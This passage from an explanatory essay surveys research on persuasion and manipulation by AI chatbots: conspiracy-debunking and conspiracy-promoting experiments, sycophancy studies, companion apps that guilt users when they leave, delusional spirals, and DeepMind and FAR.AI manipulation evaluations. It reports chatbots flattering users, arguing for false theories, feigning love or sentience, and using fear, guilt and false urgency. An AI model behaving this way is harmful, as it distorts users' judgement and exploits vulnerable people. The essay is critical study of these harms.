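| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Pretending to be human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, guilt, threats, making people doubt their sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Simulated emotion, a human name, speaking as "I" | Intermediate |
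| Trust and rapport | Flattery, shared interests, agreeing with everything | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, framing, cherry-picked information | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to views or mood | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because choosing reasons that matter to the listener is part of explaining something well. It becomes dangerous when combined with other techniques, for example when a chatbot learns that someone is anxious and then frightens them. Trust ranks in the middle because it makes people more receptive to both good and bad arguments.

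El-Sayed and colleagues ranked the mechanisms by their judgement of harm to autonomy, not by measuring how well each one works, and they invite others to contest the ranking. Its weakness is that it considers each mechanism separately. They warn that persuasion in a long conversation can happen in small steps that people may not notice. Weeks of friendliness could do more harm than a single clumsy threat, even though friendliness ranks lower. Real conversations also mix the categories, as when a fitness coach cites sound research on exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

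### Influence without a clear intention

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it, and Noggle only if someone attempts to lead another person astray. It isn't clear that a language model intends anything. If it doesn't, a chatbot could flatter and frighten people without manipulating them under either definition.

In many cases, the people behind the chatbot settle the matter. In the petition experiments, researchers told the model to get signatures without revealing that aim. Their intention was perfectly clear, and the model was the means by which they carried it out. The harder cases are those in which nobody planned the influence. A company might train a model on whatever keeps people talking, and the model might come to make them feel guilty about leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses:

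- Manipulation needs no intention at all.
- It does need one, so the company's chatbot isn't manipulating anyone.
- Such a chatbot manipulates in a looser sense, or its influence merely resembles manipulation.
- It manipulates if it works without regard to people's reasons.
- It manipulates if its designers failed to take enough care to prevent this.

Human cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require conscious intent. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, although she has no conscious wish to do so. Small children manipulate their parents without any elaborate plan. Anyone who accepts these as cases of manipulation can't rule out manipulation by a chatbot merely because it has no conscious plan.

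Klenk's test is the most useful for software because it applies to how a system selects its messages. The reward model in the 2025 experiments picked replies by their predicted effect, regardless of whether they gave people reasons or merely wore them down. Engineers can inspect this indifference to reasons without settling whether the system has a mind. In 2021, Klenk went further and suggested that machines might be unable to influence people in any other way, since most couldn't understand cause and effect. That premise is much harder to defend for today's models, which can explain the reasons for their advice. A developer could also train a reward model to score the quality of the reasons in replies rather than the replies' predicted effect.

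El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs rather than manipulative agents. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition is practical for testing because it needs no theory of machine intentions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues build on it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments at Google DeepMind. They count manipulative tactics as a sign of process harm and changes in belief or behaviour as a sign of outcome harm. But they still describe manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing people's reasoning, so they don't entirely avoid the question of intention.

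An output-based definition also has a drawback, because a transcript shows which facts the chatbot gave but not which ones it left out, who instructed it, or why. A reviewer who sees only the text can miss the hidden aim that concerns Susser and colleagues and the indifference that concerns Klenk.

### The argument from facts

Chatbots seem to persuade people largely with information. This was the conclusion of the British experiments, and Akbulut and colleagues cite similar findings from the United States, Canada and Poland. One could build a reassuring argument on them:

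1. Someone who gives people relevant facts that they can examine is persuading them rationally.
2. Language models change people's minds mainly by giving them such facts.
3. So language models mainly persuade people rationally.
4. Rational persuasion respects people's ability to decide for themselves and does no process harm.
5. So persuasion by language models is mainly benign.

Even if everything before the conclusion is true, the argument establishes at most that the method of persuasion is respectable. Persuasion without process harm can still cause outcome harm, as the eating disorder example shows.

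The claim that models rely on facts people can examine is also doubtful, for three reasons. The first is that a model told to defend a position will mostly present facts that favour it, and every one of them may be true. Suppose there are ten equally good points for a policy and ten against, and a voter knows two of each. A chatbot adds the other eight points in favour. The voter now knows ten points for the policy and two against, so they know more but have a less balanced view. Noggle would call this manipulative if the chatbot's operator left out the opposing points on purpose, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among their mechanisms.

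Another reason is the quantity of claims. At full speed, the models in the comparison with human experts made more than two checkable claims a minute. Nobody can check claims at that rate while also reading and replying. El-Sayed and colleagues write that arguments in a language or jargon the audience can't understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Arguments that arrive too fast to assess may be manipulation too. The analogy is imperfect because people can save a chat and check it later, but an experiment that asks for their opinion a minute after the chat measures the effect of claims they haven't checked.

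Finally, the evidence conflicts on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. If they do, people may be reacting to how well informed the chatbot seems, a rule of thumb that a persuader can exploit. It would be unfair to call these people irrational, because most of what anyone knows comes from trusting sources that seem knowledgeable. Someone who believes a plausible falsehood may have reasoned sensibly, and the fault lies with whoever supplied the falsehood. In either case, it is more accurate to say that models persuade with claims than with facts, since claims support the argument only when they are true.

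Defenders of the argument have two good replies. First, people may learn something, and participants did report learning more from conversations that contained more information. The voter in the example has learned eight true things, which is worth something even if the overall picture is skewed. Second, human advocates are also selective. Barristers, campaigners and charity fundraisers all present one side, and few people think they manipulate everyone they talk to.

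But a jury knows which side a barrister is on and also hears from the other side. A chatbot can easily meet the first condition by stating whose case it is making, and can partly meet the second by giving the best opposing arguments when asked. If it did both and somebody had checked its claims, a persuasive chatbot would be about as defensible as an honest campaigner. It could also be open and still be effective. In the eight-week experiment with American voters, open argument worked far better than quiet remarks. The argument from facts is therefore reasonable for an open, accurate advocate, but it doesn't show that every chatbot that lists a lot of facts is harmless.

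### Four hard cases

None of the philosophers above wrote about the chatbots discussed below, so the verdicts apply the philosophers' definitions to new cases. Where a definition depends on intentions, the relevant ones are the operator's.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Target's interests (Barnhill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
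| A bot corrects a false belief without announcing its aim | Manipulation if the operator conceals the aim | Not manipulation | Depends on why the operator uses evidence | Not manipulation |
| A charity bot lists only favourable facts | Manipulation if the bot poses as impartial | Manipulation | Depends on why the operator chose the facts | Probably manipulation |
| A companion is warm and truthful for weeks, then asks for money | Manipulation if the operator planned the request | Probably manipulation | Manipulation if the warmth is only a means to the money | Manipulation, unless the user gets fair value |
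| A health coach uses guilt to good effect | Not manipulation if the guilt is open | Manipulation if the guilt is more than the operator thinks fitting | Manipulation if guilt is only a means to compliance | Manipulation if the guilt is excessive |

**The unannounced correction.** Someone tells a chatbot that the moon landings were faked. The operator has instructed the chatbot to weaken such beliefs, and it replies with accurate, relevant evidence. Noggle and Barnhill would not object, because the person's beliefs move towards the truth. For Susser and colleagues, the case resembles the articles about calories but is less clear-cut. The person can see that the chatbot is arguing, but not that somebody told it to. Failing to mention the instruction may not be enough to make the influence hidden, but falsely claiming to have no agenda would be.

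The correction is probably justified on balance, but the operator should still announce the aim. Users can't tell whether a bot's hidden instruction is to spread the truth or a lie. A one-sentence announcement lets them decide how much to trust what follows.

A bot truthfully describes the wells that a charity has dug and the children who now have clean water, but it doesn't mention that most of each donation pays for fundraising. This is nearly Noggle's own example, and on his account it is clearly manipulation, because the operator is deliberately keeping a relevant fact out of the donor's mind. Barnhill would probably agree, because people who give on incomplete information tend to spend their money on things they wouldn't have chosen.

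Susser and colleagues might not count this as manipulation if the bot speaks in the charity's name, since everyone expects a charity to praise itself, but they would if the same words came from an apparently neutral assistant. Klenk's definition is harder to apply, because the wells are a genuine reason to give. Under that definition, an operator who chose those facts because they are reasons seems not to be manipulating donors, but one who would have used anything that raised donations is. Noggle's verdict is the most convincing of the four, because a donor who later learned about the fundraising costs would feel cheated whoever the bot had claimed to speak for and whatever the operator's motive.

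A companion chatbot talks to a lonely man every evening for six weeks. It never claims to be human or says anything false. In the seventh week, it asks him for money, as its operator had planned from the start. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation because the operator hid the purpose of the friendship. Klenk would agree, since the operator chose warmth because it would bring in money, not because it would show the man a reason to pay. Noggle would look at the man's attachment. If the operator knows that the chatbot doesn't return his affection, the operator is using an emotion that doesn't fit the facts.

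El-Sayed and colleagues go further and doubt that such a companion can be fully truthful. In their view, AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so a chatbot that seems to care always risks deceiving people about itself. Whether or not they are right, the case is troubling because the plan connecting the messages is what makes them wrong, and a reviewer could read every message without finding a lie.

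The verdict changes if the man knew from the beginning that the companion would cost money after six weeks, because he is then a customer at the end of a free trial. Barnhill's account fits this version well, since the man may be getting something he values at a price he can afford. An operator could still manipulate him by making the companion sound heartbroken whenever he thinks of cancelling.

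**A coaching app that uses guilt.** A health coaching app tells a smoker that his young daughter may lose her father. He feels guilty and quits. Susser and colleagues wouldn't call this manipulation, because he can see what the app is doing. The other accounts depend on whether the guilt is warranted. Barnhill contrasts the father's guilt trip with another parent, who tells a daughter that she was wrong to embezzle money. This isn't manipulation, because the daughter deserves to feel guilty. Some guilt seems warranted for the smoker too, because his own daughter's possible loss is a real reason to quit.

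The case would be different if the app told him every morning that he was a bad father. The guilt this caused would be out of proportion, and on Barnhill's account causing it would be manipulative even if he ended up healthier, because such guilt typically does people no good. El-Sayed and colleagues would count this as process harm, despite the good outcome. Smoking is so dangerous that one could defend the daily reproaches if nothing else worked. But if one honest reminder about his daughter would have been enough, the reproaches would have harmed him unnecessarily.

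## When extended conversations help users and when they harm them

Some of the best evidence that persuasion by a language model can help people comes from conversations with believers in conspiracy theories. The same line of research shows that a model's persuasion can also easily harm people.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and rated their confidence in it at 50 or more out of 100. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had failed because the evidence was too generic, whereas a common view in psychology was that evidence would hardly affect these beliefs because they satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging. The study used the procedure that *Just the Facts* later borrowed,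 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the model. A randomly chosen 60% of participants discussed their theory with the model, which was given their reasons for believing it and their confidence rating. The rest talked to it about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. The conversations had three turns and took 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

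When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not detectably faded. Even if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points would have remained. In the British political experiments, by contrast, most of the effect had gone within a month. One possible reason is that people who learn that a rod held out the flag on the moon have little reason to forget it, whereas people who change their minds about a tax soon hear the other side again.

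A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and on average they didn't become less confident in it. The group was too small for a precise estimate, but the difference from the other participants was statistically significant.

The first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the 2026 follow-up, compared several versions of the conversation:

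| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without evidence, the model turned to stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and precision together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the conversation's effect (range 58% to 101%). Costello and colleagues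 also found a large effect among people who distrusted AI, so participants probably weren't just deferring to a machine.

If the method works by presenting facts, it should be weaker just after a shocking event, when little is known and new theories spread quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points more after these conversations than after an irrelevant chat, roughly half the effect on older theories. The conversations also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on rebuttal and more on urging people not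 to jump to conclusions.

It is less clear whether such a conversation makes people more sceptical of the next theory. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had taken part in the debunking conversation were less likely to believe that the truth would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower.

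### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The table shows how much belief changed during the conversation, in points out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
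| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These are changes in belief from before to after the conversation, because the experiments had no neutral conversation for comparison. In earlier studies of this kind, people in neutral conversations hardly changed their beliefs, so most of the change here is probably due to persuasion.

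On average, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, even though about nine in ten were false. People who heard the case for a theory also rated the arguments as stronger, and said they learned more new information, than people who heard the case against one. They may have liked the chatbot better because it encouraged a suspicion they already had.

Other results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected GPT-4o's false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But the researchers admitted the deception and provided this correction immediately, whereas someone misled outside a laboratory may never get one.

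Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it almost as effective at debunking them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. One of the newer models, GPT-5.2, behaved similarly without that instruction. When it was supposed to promote a theory, it usually argued the other side, which lowered belief by 14 points. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers can build this kind of protection, but that the other models' safeguards did not provide it.

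Accurate claims do not fully protect users either. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model can still choose which facts to present, and a fact-checker checking them one by one will find few errors.

### Is a persuasive chatbot good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that the research on political persuasion is good news. Models persuade people with evidence and arguments, as people have always persuaded each other, and the psychological tricks that researchers tried worked less well. He thinks the new development is that persuasive conversation no longer needs a second person. He compares models to books, which have carried lies for thousands of years without giving writers control over readers. He adds that people also hear from the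 other side and will stop trusting models that keep misleading them.

Stafford considers the objection that each political camp will use models to find, twist or invent facts for its own side. He replies that this already happens, and that the facts can be partly corrupted without being totally corrupted.

The conspiracy experiments are a more serious problem for his argument, which relies on people noticing when a source is unreliable. Participants' trust in AI rose after a conversation that had promoted a mostly false theory. In the quiz experiment described earlier, people became warier of Claude after seeing through one of its false arguments, but they had to know the answer first. Stafford is probably right about public controversies, where opponents have a strong reason to expose a lie. His argument is much weaker for a private conversation about someone's health, marriage or savings,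 because no opponent is reading it.

### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advice group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions. Giving the model personal details raised the advice group's figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed even the advice with the most serious consequences.

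Immediately after the conversation, people who received advice felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. The advice may still have been useful, since someone who finally sees a doctor or asks for a raise may benefit without scoring higher on a wellbeing questionnaire three weeks later. The trial also had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of chat was better than nothing.

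The study shows that advice from a chatbot changes what people do, or at least what they report doing, so the quality of the advice matters. Here the advice was good. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those before anyone saw them.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with memory of earlier sessions, some used one with a profile of them from a survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they found it, had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation. Everyone had five sessions, so the finding about repeated use comes from comparing people's ratings over time rather than from randomly assigning them to more or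 fewer sessions.

### Agreement with whatever the user says

A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody has given it a position to defend. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. Post-training can encourage it, because people like replies that agree with them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across both the forum posts and general requests for advice, the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026),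 which describes the version of the study later published in *Science*.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The study assigned people to the models at random, so the model's agreement must have caused the difference. It is harder to say that their judgement got worse, since nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts. The effects were larger in a companion experiment that used conflicts in which the forum had blamed the person.

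Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. According to Stanford, people rated both kinds of model as equally objective, perhaps because the flattery often came in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model told him that his actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

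The effects of repeated flattery over several weeks seem to be smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them talked about personal matters with a model every other day. People with a sycophantic model ended up somewhat less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. They also felt more understood by the model over the weeks, although it had no memory of earlier sessions.

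A difference of 0.19 points is small, and it is not known whether it would grow over a year. Another experiment by the same researchers may be more worrying. People who had just talked to a sycophantic model felt less need to discuss the problem with friends or relatives, who are the people most likely to tell them they are wrong.

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 1,200 conversations, they had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four turns and then say goodbye. The app replied with a manipulative message 37% of the time, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss.

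In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for the most effective tactic, and the baseline was presumably low, because people rarely write much after saying goodbye. Still, participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the messages clearly caused people to stay. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app for good.

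De Freitas and colleagues also looked at real conversations with three chatbots, one of which was among the six apps. Between 12% and 23% of the conversations contained a goodbye, and the share rose above half among some of the longest. A tactic triggered by goodbyes would therefore mostly reach users who are already the most involved.

### Delusions in long chats

The most serious reports concern people who talk to a chatbot for weeks and come to believe, for example, that it is conscious or that they have made a world-changing discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 such cases collected by the Human Line Project. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot had professed love or close friendship,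 and it had also misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

These logs show what happened in the conversations but not what caused the delusions. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so the logs can't show how often chatbots tell people the same things without ill effect. The illness could also have come first, since someone who is becoming ill may start talking to a chatbot all day, and those chats could then make the illness worse.

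*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to show that sycophancy could cause a delusional spiral even in someone who reasons perfectly. In an invented example, a man thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that he has discovered a new law of physics. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, or 78%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 9, or 99%.

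He did the arithmetic correctly but started from a false assumption. The chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, so its replies weren't evidence about physics. The example shows how a spiral could happen, but it doesn't show how often spirals occur.

Ordinary trials can't answer that question either. Luettgau and colleagues found that mental health got worse for 6% to 8% of people in every group, whether they had discussed personal problems or hobbies. But if a chatbot caused a delusion in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,302 people would include about a quarter of a case on average. Their trial also involved a single short conversation, whereas the reported cases involve long and intensive use.

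### Does the conversation serve the user?

Users can't run a controlled trial on their own chatbot, but five questions can help them judge whether a conversation is in their interest.

Whether a long conversation helps or harms a user depends partly on who set its goal. People who ask for career advice have chosen the goal themselves, while an app that guilt-trips users when they say goodbye is overriding their stated goal of leaving. Choosing the goal isn't enough to prevent harm, though, because people who want to hear that they were right can get a sycophantic model to say so.

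If someone other than the user set the conversation's goal, it matters whether they disclose it. Honest operators have little excuse for hiding their aim. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the model would try to change their minds had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to about half.

Users should also be able to check the chatbot's claims outside the conversation. Checking a few facts will catch invented claims but not a misleading selection of true ones, so it also helps to ask what an informed critic would say. When the subject is the user's own behaviour or a great discovery, the best check is another person, preferably someone willing to disagree.

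Leaving should take one message. A chatbot that answers "goodbye" with anything other than a goodbye is probably serving someone else's interests.

A final test is whether users would still endorse the result after learning how the chatbot was trying to influence them. Their feelings at the time are a poor guide to this. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and understood them. Continuing to hold a belief isn't enough evidence either, since people with delusions do that too. The experiment in which participants heard the case for a conspiracy theory came closest to testing this directly. They had rated the chatbot highly, but after learning that it had misled them and seeing its claims corrected, they believed the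 theory less than they had at the start.

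## How manipulation by language models is tested

Before releasing a model, a company has to predict how it will behave with millions of people. This involves three separate questions: whether the model can manipulate people successfully, whether it uses manipulative tactics when nobody has asked it to, and whether it complies when a user or operator asks it to manipulate someone.

Efficacy is how much a model changes what people believe or do, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics. Neither shows whether the model will agree to a request for harmful persuasion. A model that refuses all such requests may still be very persuasive if its safeguards fail. Another may constantly urge users to hurry but only annoy them, and a third may readily argue for joining a terrorist group but do it badly.

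Researchers can find manipulative tactics and refusals by reading what a model writes, but to measure how well the manipulation works, they need people whose beliefs can change.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both efficacy and propensity. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of about equal size:

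- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro with a system prompt that gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another group talked to Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. The system prompt also told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.
- The control group read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

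Each conversation had at least five turns. Because the cards were also one-sided, the results show how much more a conversation influences people than reading slanted text does. A comparison with a neutral chat would probably have given larger effects. Gemini 3 Pro also used ordinary arguments in both kinds of conversation, so the researchers call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" and don't attribute all of it to manipulation.

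After the second rating, participants could make two commitments, one of which cost them money:

| Subject | What participants considered | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | A national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Staking an extra £1 on the chosen split |
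| Health | A stronger supplement or one with fewer side effects | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers measured belief change differently depending on where a person started. People who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to 100, for example from 60 to 80. People who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs are easy to understand but crude, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 10 to 49 does not.

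### Results by subject and country

The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy:** view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| View flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
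| View flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| View flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversation made the most difference in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who switched to the other fund. It also made people more willing to stake their bonus. On policy, it changed views and led more people to sign a petition, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, the model given only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The model instructed to use tactics reversed more people's views than the cards did, but neither version had a detectable effect on what people did.

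Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards. After talking to the model instructed to use tactics, 59% of people in the health experiments had strengthened their view, compared with 49% in finance. The researchers acknowledge that health looks like the weaker subject because the health cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were so persuasive by themselves. They also suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful on those topics.

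The financial result also needs qualifying. People staked their bonus on whatever split they had settled on, so someone who rejected the model's advice and backed the other fund apparently counted towards the result too. Talking the decision through may have made people more confident in their own plans. That confidence would be useful to someone selling a fake investment, but it doesn't show that people obeyed the chatbot. The stake could double but lose at most half its value in Britain and the United States, so investing it wasn't obviously a mistake.

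Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing to make commitments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another.

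The advice is sensible, but these comparisons don't support it, because they pool people who read cards with people who talked to the model. They show that people in different countries responded differently to the experiment as a whole. To find out whether the chatbot was more effective in one country, the researchers would have to measure the difference between the card and conversation groups in each country, then compare those differences.

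### Counting tactics

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply from the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and maligning a group of people. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal.

The model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies with the instructions as without them, but this made no detectable difference to the outcomes. It won over 49% of opponents with the instructions and 46% without them. Manipulation clearly didn't account for most of its success, but the comparison isn't precise enough to rule out a useful advantage. The counts are compatible with the instructions winning over anything from about 3 percentage points fewer opponents to 10 points more.

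People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it maligned a group or raised doubts about other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with signing or donating. These are correlations, so appeals to fear or guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade.

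The judge's mistakes could also hide a real connection. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the judge more than with lay raters, but that agreement was still low (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The study doesn't establish that manipulative tactics are ineffective. Instructions to manipulate raised the share of strengthened views by 7 percentage points in finance and the share of flipped views by 14 points in health. More frequent use of the tactics may have caused those differences, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Only the model that wasn't told to use the tactics was told not to deceive, which may also have contributed to the differences.

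A model with a hidden goal has still been given a side to argue. To test something closer to ordinary use, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant and told the tested model only to help with the decision. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies. In the same kind of simulation, the figure was 22.3% with a hidden goal and 64.5% with instructions to manipulate. Both were more than twice as high as with real people, so the 1.9% may also be too high. Even so, that rate would mean 19,000 manipulative replies in every million. The 1.9% also comes only from conversations about policy, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in a companion app that earns more when users stay.

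An earlier, smaller test gave different results depending on the measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to. But an experiment with 610 participants found no significant difference in efficacy between the two models. Google DeepMind relied mainly on efficacy when it decided that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the company's risk threshold.

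Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, argue that this experiment was too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, the estimated odds of changing someone's mind were more than twice as high with the new model as with the old one, but the margins of error were very wide. They are right that such a test can't show that two models are equally effective. They also think the new model is most likely more persuasive, which is a reasonable guess, but the results are also consistent with no difference. The later study with 10,101 participants didn't answer the question because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

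Counting manipulative tactics is still worthwhile because manipulation harms a person's decision-making even when it fails to persuade them, but the counts can't be used to rank models by influence. A developer might train a model to stop using fear and guilt, which would lower its count but could leave it just as persuasive. If those tactics put people off, the model could even become slightly more persuasive without them.

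### Whether a model will agree to persuade

Akbulut and colleagues didn't test whether Gemini 3 Pro would refuse a dangerous request. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind separately tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and several universities created the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval to measure this kind of compliance. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, describe a test with 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories range from harmless facts and opinions, through controversial issues, conspiracy theories and attacks on human control of AI, to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as mass murder and human trafficking. The test works as follows:

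1. The researchers instruct the model to persuade a user that one of the statements is right.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, with a belief of between 0 and 20 out of 100.
3. The model and the simulated user talk, usually for three turns.
4. A judge model marks each of the tested model's replies as an attempt to persuade or not, while another model checks for refusals.

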